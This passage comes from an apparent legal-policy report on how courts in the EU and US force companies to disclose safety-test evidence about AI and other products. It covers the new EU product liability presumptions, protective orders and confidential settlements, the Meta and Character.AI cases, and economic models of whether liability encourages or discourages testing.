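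Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider everyone's legitimate interests, including third parties'. A company can't withhold test results just by calling them a trade secret, because the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents, restricting access to hearings or allowing only redacted copies.

Article 9 also lets the court require a defendant to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand. According to the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A manufacturer with thousands of incident reports might have to sort them by type of failure and software version. Like an American defendant, it would not have to run a new test.

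The directive leaves disclosure of evidence held by third parties to national law, so claimants may be unable to obtain an outside evaluator's raw data unless the manufacturer can get it. The recitals also protect legally privileged material, but Reed Smith warns companies that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. Workday's successful privilege claim relied on a declaration from its in-house counsel about how lawyers had directed the tests. A medical device company that organized its testing the same way could easily lose a similar claim in those countries.

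### The presumptions in Article 10

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in five situations. The defendant has the right to rebut every presumption, but the article doesn't specify how, so the last column lists the most natural responses.

| Situation | Court presumes | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Show that it had nothing more to disclose, or prove that the product was safe |
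| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the product complied, that the rule concerns a different risk, or that the product was safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances causes the harm | Defect | Show that the use was unforeseeable or that something else caused the failure |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Prove that the harm had another cause |
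| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

Raising some doubt may not be enough to rebut a presumption. In Germany, a party must prove the opposite to rebut a legal presumption. An ordinary presumption in an American federal court is much weaker, because a defendant can meet it with some contrary evidence.

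The last situation in the table is the most important for AI. The recitals list machine learning as one source of excessive difficulty, along with innovative medical devices and causal links that would require the claimant to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but doesn't have to prove that difficulty.

### A faulty insulin pump

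Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a new insulin pump that relies on AI to predict her blood sugar and set her doses. One night it gives her a large dose while her blood sugar is already falling, and she has a seizure. She sues and presents her hospital records and the pump's dose history, which should make her claim plausible. She also asks for the manufacturer's tests of how often the pump gives too much insulin.

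If the manufacturer refuses to disclose its tests after the court has found her request proportionate, the court presumes that the pump is defective. She still has to establish that the defect caused her seizure. The court could presume this too, because a seizure is a typical result of too much insulin. However, Article 10 applies this presumption where a defect "has been established", and a manufacturer may argue that a presumed defect doesn't count. To rebut the presumption of defect, the manufacturer would have to show that the pump was safe, and its best evidence would probably be the tests it withheld.

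The manufacturer could also keep the tests secret and accept losing the case, paying €100,000 for one seizure to avoid helping 500 other users bring similar claims worth €50 million in total. But each of those users could ask for the same report, and the manufacturer would face the same presumption every time it refused.

Suppose the manufacturer discloses the tests, and they show a dangerous overdose on one night in 2,000. With 50,000 users, that would be about 25 overdoses a night. She could use these results to prove the defect directly. The manufacturer might answer that people who inject their own insulin make dangerous mistakes more often, and the court would have to decide how much safety the public can expect from such a device. The manufacturer could not escape liability just by listing overdoses among the side effects. If she wins, other users also benefit, because the recitals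 allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice took that approach to pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The approach suits software well, since everyone on the same version runs the same code.

Finally, the manufacturer may never have run the tests. It would then have nothing to disclose, so the presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply. But EU law requires a clinical evaluation of medical devices, and a manufacturer without one has broken a mandatory safety rule. The recitals give a similar example of a product that lacks a legally required way to log its operation. The claimant would need to show that the rule was meant to prevent overdoses, which should not be hard.

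An AI wellness app that does not count as a medical device may have no such testing duty. A user harmed by its advice would have to show an obvious malfunction or rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and a slightly wrong prediction is much less obvious. Under the excessive difficulty rule, the user would have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps by having an expert test the app.

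The directive's "development risk" defense also offers little help to a manufacturer that never tested its product. It applies only if the manufacturer proves that the defect was undiscoverable given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on its own failure to run a standard test that would have revealed the problem.

### Inferring a defect in American courts

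American juries can also infer negligence from an accident under *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), California's highest court applied the doctrine to a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. The EU's legislators chose almost the same example eighty years later.

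Under the malfunction doctrine in product liability, a jury can similarly infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong if the failure is of a kind that defects usually cause and the plaintiff can rule out other causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), New York's highest court let a family pursue their claim that a refrigerator's wiring caused a fatal house fire because they had evidence that the stove, the other suspected source, did not cause it. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a suit over a Toyota Camry's sudden acceleration go to a jury even though the plaintiff's experts could not identify the precise software fault.

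Plaintiffs can win cases with these doctrines, but the doctrines put little pressure on a company to disclose its tests. The inference depends on the circumstances of the accident, not on whether the company cooperated, and the jury is usually free to reject it, so a company can disclose nothing and still win. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is a partial exception. A patient woke from an appendectomy with an injured shoulder, and California's highest court applied *res ipsa loquitur* to everyone who had treated him while he was unconscious, so that they would have to explain what had happened. Courts have seldom extended that reasoning to manufacturers.

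The doctrines are also easier to apply to a pump than to a chatbot. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations has many possible causes, so neither an American jury nor a European court could easily infer a defect from the death alone. In the United States, the pressure to disclose comes from discovery orders and the Rule 37 sanctions for disobeying them, which judges can tailor or withhold. A European court that finds a failure to disclose must presume that the product is defective.

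### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law for other harms, the AI Liability Directive, on September 28, 2022, but later withdrew it. The directive covered claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main tools as lighter requirements for evidence, court orders for evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. For AI systems classed as high-risk under EU law, including hiring tools, a person could have sought such an order even before suing. If the provider disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

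This would have helped people like Mobley. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives AI discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would have simplified. Businesses could also have benefited, because the proposal was not limited to individuals or physical harm.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it on October 6, because it did not expect governments to agree. A committee of the European Parliament had called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued that it would have led to fragmented rules, IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Her argument has some merit, since the proposal set only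 minimum standards and countries could have added to them. But withdrawing it leaves fault-based claims to 27 national systems, so the rules are not much less fragmented without it.

Victims of discrimination can still turn to national law, the lawyer Peter Craddock says in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. EU equality law also shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts can be hard to get. In *Meister v. Speech Design* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could take the company's refusal into account. This is much weaker than a disclosure order backed by a presumption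 against a company that disobeys.

Some politicians want the proposal back. In an October 2026 debate, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal "a big mistake", according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook.

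### Objections from industry and consumer groups

During negotiations on the product liability directive, industry associations argued that its presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof. The rule on excessive difficulty best supports their argument, because a manufacturer can disclose everything and still face a presumption. Under the recitals, however, the claimant must first show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can contest every part of the claim.

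The change is also smaller than it seems to Americans. European courts often require a high degree of probability, and a German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. The directive accepts "likely" in difficult cases, which brings European claimants closer to the American standard of "more likely than not", and the manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

Industry also worried that claimants would use disclosure to search for trade secrets. The limits in Article 9 address this fairly well on paper, but many judges have little experience with large technical disclosures, so the protection may be uneven at first.

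BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, had the opposite complaint. It wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof, because an injured person may be unable to show even that a defect is likely. The objection is that a manufacturer might then have to disprove a defect whenever someone was hurt near its product. This seems reasonable for a simple product such as a kettle, but it is less persuasive for an AI system whose developer holds the model, the logs and the tests.

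### National laws at the deadline

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the necessary laws, and many will be late. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Germany then passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

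The delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to create a presumption that national law lacks. The claimant might instead have to seek damages from the state for failing to implement the directive.

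The national versions also differ, although the directive is supposed to prevent stricter or weaker rules on most points. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing. The presumption of defectiveness would therefore be especially important in Finland. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

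The new rules cover products that companies first sell, supply or put into service in the EU after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The recitals to the new rules treat a substantially modified product as newly released, even if the modification came from a software update or an AI system's own continuous learning. A model released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after an update that made it riskier and changed its purpose or performance in a way its developer had not foreseen, but not after a routine update.

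No court has yet decided a case under the new rules, because no product is new enough to fall under them. The first rulings will probably take years, since someone has to be injured by a new product, sue and ask for the evidence before a judge can decide what counts as failing to disclose it.

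## Protective orders, settlements and what reaches the public

A plaintiff who obtains a test report in an American lawsuit can rarely publish it or give it to a regulator. A protective order usually limits who may see the report, and most cases settle before anyone presents it in open court.

### The path of a test report

Suppose a chatbot company gives a bereaved family's lawyers a report showing that its model often encouraged testers who posed as suicidal teenagers. The two sides have probably already agreed on a protective order to avoid arguing over each document. Rule 26(c) requires good cause for the order, but judges usually sign agreed orders without seeing the documents they will cover. The company can mark the report "confidential", which lets the family and their experts read it, or "attorneys' eyes only", which prevents even the family from reading it. If the lawyers challenge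 the marking, the company must show that disclosure would cause specific harm. Lawyers often don't challenge it, because they can still use the report in the case.

The public has little claim to the report at this stage. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a religious group sued two newspapers for libel, and the newspapers wanted to publish what they learned about its donors in discovery. The Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding this, because the newspapers could get the information only through the court's rules and because pretrial exchanges had not traditionally been public. Federal rules also bar parties from filing most discovery material until they use it in the case, so a reporter who checks the court file won't find the report.

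The public's claim becomes stronger once a lawyer files the report to support a motion, since people can't judge a court's decision without seeing what it relied on. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), a consumer group wanted documents about alleged power failures in Chrysler vehicles. The plaintiffs had filed them while asking the court to make Chrysler warn drivers. The Ninth Circuit held that the company needed compelling reasons for secrecy if the motion was "more than tangentially related" to the merits. In federal courts in the western states, the standards are roughly as follows:

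| Use of the report | What the company must show to keep it secret |
|---|---|
| Lawyers exchange it | Good cause, if someone challenges the marking |
| A lawyer files it in a dispute over discovery | Good cause |
| A lawyer files it with a motion on the merits, such as summary judgment | Compelling reasons, backed by specific facts |
| A lawyer shows it to the jury | Compelling reasons, which are hard to establish for evidence at a public trial |

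A trade secret can be a compelling reason to seal a court record, but embarrassment or the risk of more lawsuits is not enough. A chatbot company could therefore probably black out its test prompts but not its model's failure rate.

California's state courts require an "overriding interest" to seal a court record, and the judge must seal as little as possible. But those rules exempt papers filed in discovery disputes, so the two sides could argue about a testing report for years without making it public.

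### How regulators get discovered documents

A regulator can demand the report from the company. The protective order restricts people who received the report through the lawsuit, and doesn't stop the company from handing over its own records. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and the order may forbid the family's lawyers from describing what they have read.

A sharing clause in the protective order avoids this problem by letting the lawyers pass safety information to an agency. In 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommended such a clause for every protective order and settlement in a vehicle case. Companies don't have to agree to it, and a plaintiff who needs documents quickly may accept an order without it.

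If the protective order has no such clause, the agency can ask the judge for permission to intervene and request a change to the order. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favored giving discovery material to litigants in related lawsuits, so the states suing OpenAI would have a good argument for obtaining the families' documents. An agency can also subpoena the plaintiffs' lawyers, but courts disagree about whether a subpoena overrides a protective order. The Ninth Circuit lets a federal grand jury subpoena override one. In *Martindell v. ITT* (1979), the federal appeals court in New York refused to give prosecutors testimony that witnesses had provided in reliance on a protective order.

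A settlement can end most of these options because it often requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy what they received. The regulator then has to get the report from the company. Even if it succeeds, the public may not see the report, because the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold confidential business information.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. Her parents sued General Motors (GM) in 2011. Their engineering expert took apart the ignition switch from her car and compared it with newer ones. GM had strengthened the switch around 2006 without changing the part number, which made the change very hard for others to notice. The old switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. In an April 2013 deposition,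 the engineer responsible for the switch denied authorizing the change.

GM settled confidentially with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013 and began its recall in February 2014, about two and a half years after they sued. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that the Meltons' expert had discovered what GM's own investigators had missed for years.

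NHTSA already had much of the relevant information. In 2007, one of its officials proposed an investigation into Cobalt airbags that had failed to open, and the agency had a Wisconsin state trooper's report suggesting that the ignition switch was involved. A review panel saw no clear trend and declined to investigate. The lawsuit provided the missing explanation, but NHTSA got it only when GM began the recall, more than six years after the agency's first review.

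### Firestone, Goodyear and confidential settlements

Secrecy did more damage in the Firestone case. Treads were peeling off Firestone tires, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. According to a later New York Times investigation, a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a consultant recognized the pattern by 1996 but did not tell NHTSA because they feared a weak investigation would clear the tires and hurt their cases. Meanwhile, Firestone was settling suits and keeping its documents confidential.

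In 1998, an insurance researcher at State Farm sent NHTSA a list of 21 tread failures, but the agency took no action. It opened an investigation in May 2000, three months after a Houston television station reported on the crashes. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires that August, four years after the lawyers had noticed the problem. NHTSA eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths.

Congress responded within months with the TREAD Act, which requires vehicle and tire makers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries, complaints and foreign recalls. As a result, the regulator no longer has to depend on lawyers to report a pattern. But the law had been in force for years when NHTSA overlooked the GM switch defect, so the agency also needs staff who can interpret the data.

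The tire in *Goodyear v. Haeger*, the case about concealed heat tests, stayed in use for years after Goodyear stopped making it in 2003. Protective orders and confidential settlements kept evidence from dozens of suits away from NHTSA until an Arizona judge ordered its release. The agency opened an investigation in December 2017 and linked the tire to eight deaths between 1998 and 2015. Goodyear recalled it in 2022.

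The silence of the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Firestone tire cases is just as relevant to AI as the company's conduct, though critics usually blame the company. A law firm with thirty chatbot cases has a strong interest in winning them and no general duty to warn the public about the product. It also has a reason not to alert a regulator, because if the regulator investigated and found nothing wrong, the defense would use that finding in all thirty cases.

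### The tobacco archives

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and lost for decades. The companies' documents became widely available only after states sued in the 1990s. Minnesota's attorney general and a health insurer, Blue Cross, sued in 1994 and obtained tens of millions of pages. The companies claimed privilege over many of the most sensitive documents, including scientific research they had routed through lawyers. A Minnesota judge ordered about 39,000 of them released, partly because the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. That exception to privilege would be much harder to apply to Workday's bias tests without evidence of similar misconduct.

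The case settled in May 1998, near the end of the trial. The settlement required the companies to keep the documents open to the public. A larger agreement with 46 states that November required them to post documents online, and the University of California, San Francisco, still runs a searchable archive.

Regulators had known the main health risk since 1964, when the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The documents showed what the companies knew about addiction and how they controlled nicotine levels. The Food and Drug Administration used some of this evidence, including leaked papers, when it tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority, and Congress granted it in 2009. Federal regulation came 11 years after the public archive, which itself came 44 years after the first suits.

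The archive exists because the states bargained for documents as well as money. An injured family has much less reason to seek documents, especially if the company offers more money for silence.

### Laws against secret settlements

Some states limit what parties can hide. A 1990 Florida law forbids courts from concealing a "public hazard" and makes agreements that conceal one unenforceable. The term includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. News organizations can challenge such an agreement. A dangerous chatbot might qualify as a public hazard, but the challenger would have to suspect that the parties to the settlement were hiding something. Texas presumes that settlement agreements and even some unfiled discovery material are open to the public if they concern a probable danger to public health or safety.

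California restricts secrecy in settlements of sexual abuse and harassment claims. A broader bill that covered dangerous products failed in 2022. Since the 1990s, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal law against secrecy orders, but none has passed.

Opponents of laws limiting confidentiality argue that it encourages companies to settle and protects trade secrets, and that sealed settlements are rare anyway. The Federal Judicial Center's 2004 study found sealed agreements in fewer than half of one percent of federal civil cases, but it missed most confidential settlements because parties usually don't file them with the court. The trade secrets argument is stronger, though a law could protect source code and test prompts while still allowing failure rates to be disclosed.

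A limited reporting duty may be more useful than a ban. Federal consumer product law already requires a manufacturer to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when at least three suits over deaths or serious injuries from the same product end in settlements or judgments for the plaintiffs within a set two-year period. A similar rule for AI systems would alert a regulator without revealing what each family received.

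### The Meta trials

The 2026 trials over Meta's effect on young users show how much internal research a large technology company can be forced to reveal, though they concern social media rather than AI. The trials may also be a guide to the state suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims in those suits with the claims against Meta.

Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked some of this research to the public in 2021, before the litigation. When 33 states sued Meta in October 2023, their complaint had long redactions. A version unsealed the next month showed that the company had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 between early 2019 and mid-2023, according to techyes' *The states suing Meta over youth mental health* (2023).

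More research became public in November 2025, when the court unsealed papers from suits that included claims by school districts. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said Meta had "buried internal research". Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, which could have affected their answers, so the objection has some merit. But if Meta had published the study, other researchers could have judged the method.

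Meta lost two jury trials in one week in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had violated consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that the evidence in the two cases drew on millions of internal documents, and that jurors saw executives' emails, presentations and staff studies. One study presented in Los Angeles, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that parental supervision had little connection with whether teenagers could control their use.

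In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained in discovery. EPIC also mentions a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta in New Mexico that month. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Oakland trial was supposed to last through October, but Meta settled with 52 attorneys general after less than ten days. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

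The judge approved the settlement the same day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the maximum cost at $17.2 billion over ten years and says Meta has six months to change its apps. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists the main changes for teenagers:

- a two-hour daily limit by default, which teenagers can't change without a parent
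- an overnight block from midnight to 6 a.m.
- a pause in push notifications while school is in session
- the option of a feed that isn't personalized

Shahid compares these with the advertising restrictions in the 1998 tobacco settlement. The tobacco companies also had to open their files, whereas a time limit on Instagram doesn't require Meta to release its studies or conduct new ones. An outside researcher could measure whether the new limits help teenagers, but would still need Meta's data to do it well.

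The states gave up the rest of the trial in exchange for the money and the changes. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had begun testifying the night before the deal, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Mark Zuckerberg never testified and there was no verdict. Documents the states had planned to use in September and October did not become exhibits in that trial. Some may still come out, because thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

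### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, agreed in early 2026 to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit over its chatbots and four other suits, after a judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. The parties did not disclose the terms. Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. Because there was no trial, any safety tests her lawyers had obtained never reached a jury.

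Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

A company's bankruptcy filing automatically stops, or "stays", most lawsuits against the company over past events, including discovery in those lawsuits. A family with a pending claim must ask the bankruptcy judge for permission to continue, or file a claim and wait for a share of whatever money remains. The stay has an exception for governments that enforce health, safety and consumer protection laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) explains that the exception depends on whether the state is acting as a regulator or like any other creditor. In one case, *In re NM Solar Group, Inc*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico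 let some of the state attorney general's claims against a company continue but not others.

Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies over its treatment of children could therefore probably continue at least in part, although the state would have to collect any penalties through the bankruptcy. The stay also doesn't normally protect other defendants, so a family that had sued Google as well, as Garcia did, could keep seeking Google's records. Creditors could also use bankruptcy Rule 2004, which lets them ask the court for permission to question the company and examine its documents. Judges are often reluctant to let this replace discovery in a pending lawsuit.

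Character.ai is selling its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms usually isn't responsible for past injuries, so it has little reason to preserve evidence about them. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court planned to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

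The platform's buyer would get the AI models, adult users' accounts and chats, and perhaps useful monitoring data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. If a user later died, such a score could help prove that the company had noticed the danger. Jones adds that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Those records could support claims that the company trained its models on children's conversations without permission.

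Forty-two attorneys general oppose the proposed terms of Character.ai's sale. They point out that the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), some promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but their chats are also the main evidence in the injury cases, and someone would have to pay to preserve them after the company closed down.

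The states' request about the models creates a similar conflict. They want the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cite Federal Trade Commission orders that made companies destroy such models. If the judge ordered that here, an expert could no longer test the version a particular teenager had used. The judge could avoid this by requiring a neutral custodian to keep a copy that only courts could open. A privacy ombudsman is already advising on the sale, but the ombudsman's job is to protect users' data, not to preserve evidence for lawsuits.

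Bankruptcy can also make records public. The opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and its settlement required it to give internal documents to a public archive, which has released more than a million of them. The states could ask for Character.AI's safety tests on similar terms, with users' conversations removed, but their objections so far have mostly been about child safety and the sale of personal data.

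## Whether liability leads companies to test more or less

A company that expects to hand over its test records in court may change which tests it runs. Liability could make it test more, because fixing a defect before release often costs less than paying for the injuries, and a record of careful work helps the defense. Kierans and colleagues use this argument to claim that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers.

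Liability could also make a company test less. A bad result is evidence that the company knew of a danger, and can support punitive damages. A company can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. If it tests under its lawyers' direction, as Workday did, it may be able to keep the result privileged.

### An illustrative model

Suppose a developer can test a new chatbot for a dangerous defect at a cost of $1 million, and there is a 20% chance that the defect exists. These figures and the ones below are illustrative. Fixing the defect would cost $5 million. If the developer leaves it in place, there is a 50% chance that someone sues successfully. Damages would be $40 million, or $100 million if the developer knew about the defect.

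| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 | $4 million |
| Test and fix any defect | 1 + 0.2 × 5 | $2 million |
| Test and leave any defect | 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 | $11 million |

Testing and fixing is cheapest here. But if a fix costs $F$ million dollars, testing and fixing costs $1 + 0.2F$ million dollars, so not testing, which costs 4 million dollars, is cheaper once $F$ is above 15. If courts added 20 million dollars to the damages for failing to test, not testing would cost 6 million dollars and the threshold would rise to 25 million dollars.

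The extra damages for knowing about the defect do not affect the $15 million threshold. Even if damages were always $40 million, the developer would gain nothing by paying for a test and then ignoring the result.

Those extra damages matter when the developer can learn the price of a fix only by testing. This is often true of AI, since one failure may need a new filter and another may require retraining the model. Suppose half of all defects cost $5 million to fix and half cost $60 million. The developer would fix the cheap ones and leave the expensive ones. With $100 million in damages for a known defect, testing would cost

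$$1 + 0.2\,(0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 50) = 6.5$$

or $6.5 million, against $4 million for not testing. With damages of $40 million either way, the 50 becomes 20 and testing costs only $3.5 million. In this version, the prospect of a damaging record does stop the test. The $20 million penalty for failing to test would not be enough to change that, because ignorance would still cost only $6 million.

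The model leaves out several reasons to test. Engineers need results to improve the product, and customers may ask for them. Even if the company doesn't test, users, journalists or a plaintiff's expert may find the defect, and a court can decide that the company should have known about it. The plaintiff may also never get the testing record, in which case knowing about a defect would add less to the company's liability than the model assumes.

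Other omitted factors could lead companies to test less. For example, a developer can release a product first and correct it later. Spier, a Harvard law professor, modeled product buybacks and found that a manufacturer's ability to take products back weakens its incentive to design them safely. A software update is usually much cheaper than a buyback, so this effect could be stronger for AI.

### Economic theory

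Economists have studied this question since at least 1992. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes two papers from that year, one by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell and one by Shavell alone. Both found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes gains as much as society does from learning about a danger.

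The conclusions about negligence were less certain. Kaplow and Shavell argued that a negligence rule can lead companies to gather too much information, because a company that meets the standard of care avoids all liability. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that the result depends on details such as whether courts judge the decision to investigate or only the precautions the company took.

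The favorable result for strict liability assumes that injurers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose that in the illustrative model every unfixed defect does $40 million of harm, but only half lead to a successful suit. Testing and fixing would be worthwhile for society if the fix cost less than $35 million, but worthwhile for the developer only if it cost less than $15 million. Weak enforcement can therefore discourage testing even when knowing about a defect carries no extra penalty.

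Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when companies can buy liability insurance, learning whether a product is dangerous can leave a company worse off, even if the information is free. A company that doesn't know can buy coverage at an average price, but if it investigates, it may discover that it belongs in the expensive group. Their model assumes that courts and insurers can observe precautions perfectly, which is unrealistic for AI. In practice, insurance may distort incentives further. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there can insure against ordinary liability but not against the punishment for ignoring a known danger.

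*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) comes closest to the problem of discoverable records. In this model, each firm decides whether to pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If the law requires disclosure, a firm can't stay silent about bad news, so the information is worth less to it and fewer firms investigate. If disclosure is voluntary, firms reveal only good news. Consumers become suspicious of silence, but can't tell a firm that is hiding something from one that never looked. Either rule can be better for society, with or without liability for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect, because consumers expect full compensation and ignore the risk.

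Their model is about disclosure to customers before a purchase, whereas discovery gives information to an opponent after an injury. It shows that forced disclosure can reduce testing, but not how often this happens.

### Evidence from other industries

The available studies suggest that liability encourages safety work, but none measures how many tests companies run. In 1993, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared liability costs and research spending among large American manufacturers. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending, and very high costs with less. Research spending includes much more than safety testing, so this is moderate evidence about innovation but weak evidence about testing.

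Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients. Doctors apparently provide more care when they can be sued. The study has a good comparison group, but it is a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to liability, because a scan usually protects the doctor who orders it, while a failed safety test can help thousands of plaintiffs.

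Workers' compensation resembles strict liability as economists use the term because it generally pays for injuries regardless of fault. Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1990 that it had substantially reduced workplace deaths. They did not measure whether employers inspected their workplaces more often.

There is good evidence that fear of litigation changed what employees wrote down at the carmaker General Motors. A 2008 GM presentation told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in their reports. Anton Valukas, who investigated the ignition switch failures for GM, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to. This evidence doesn't show that GM ran fewer tests.

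### Research at Meta

Meta is the best-documented case of a technology company reconsidering research into its own products. In September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked studies of teenage girls using Instagram, Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior executives. He asked whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues and wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, Digitpatrox's repost of a Verge article.

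9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treats the email as a proposal to cut back on safety research. The quoted passages are more ambivalent, since Zuckerberg also thought Meta deserved praise for the research. One executive called continuing it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to problems clearly linked to Meta's products. Another listed options that included disbanding the teams that studied sensitive subjects, but executives recommended centralizing the teams instead. The discussion was mainly about leaks and bad press, so it is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits.

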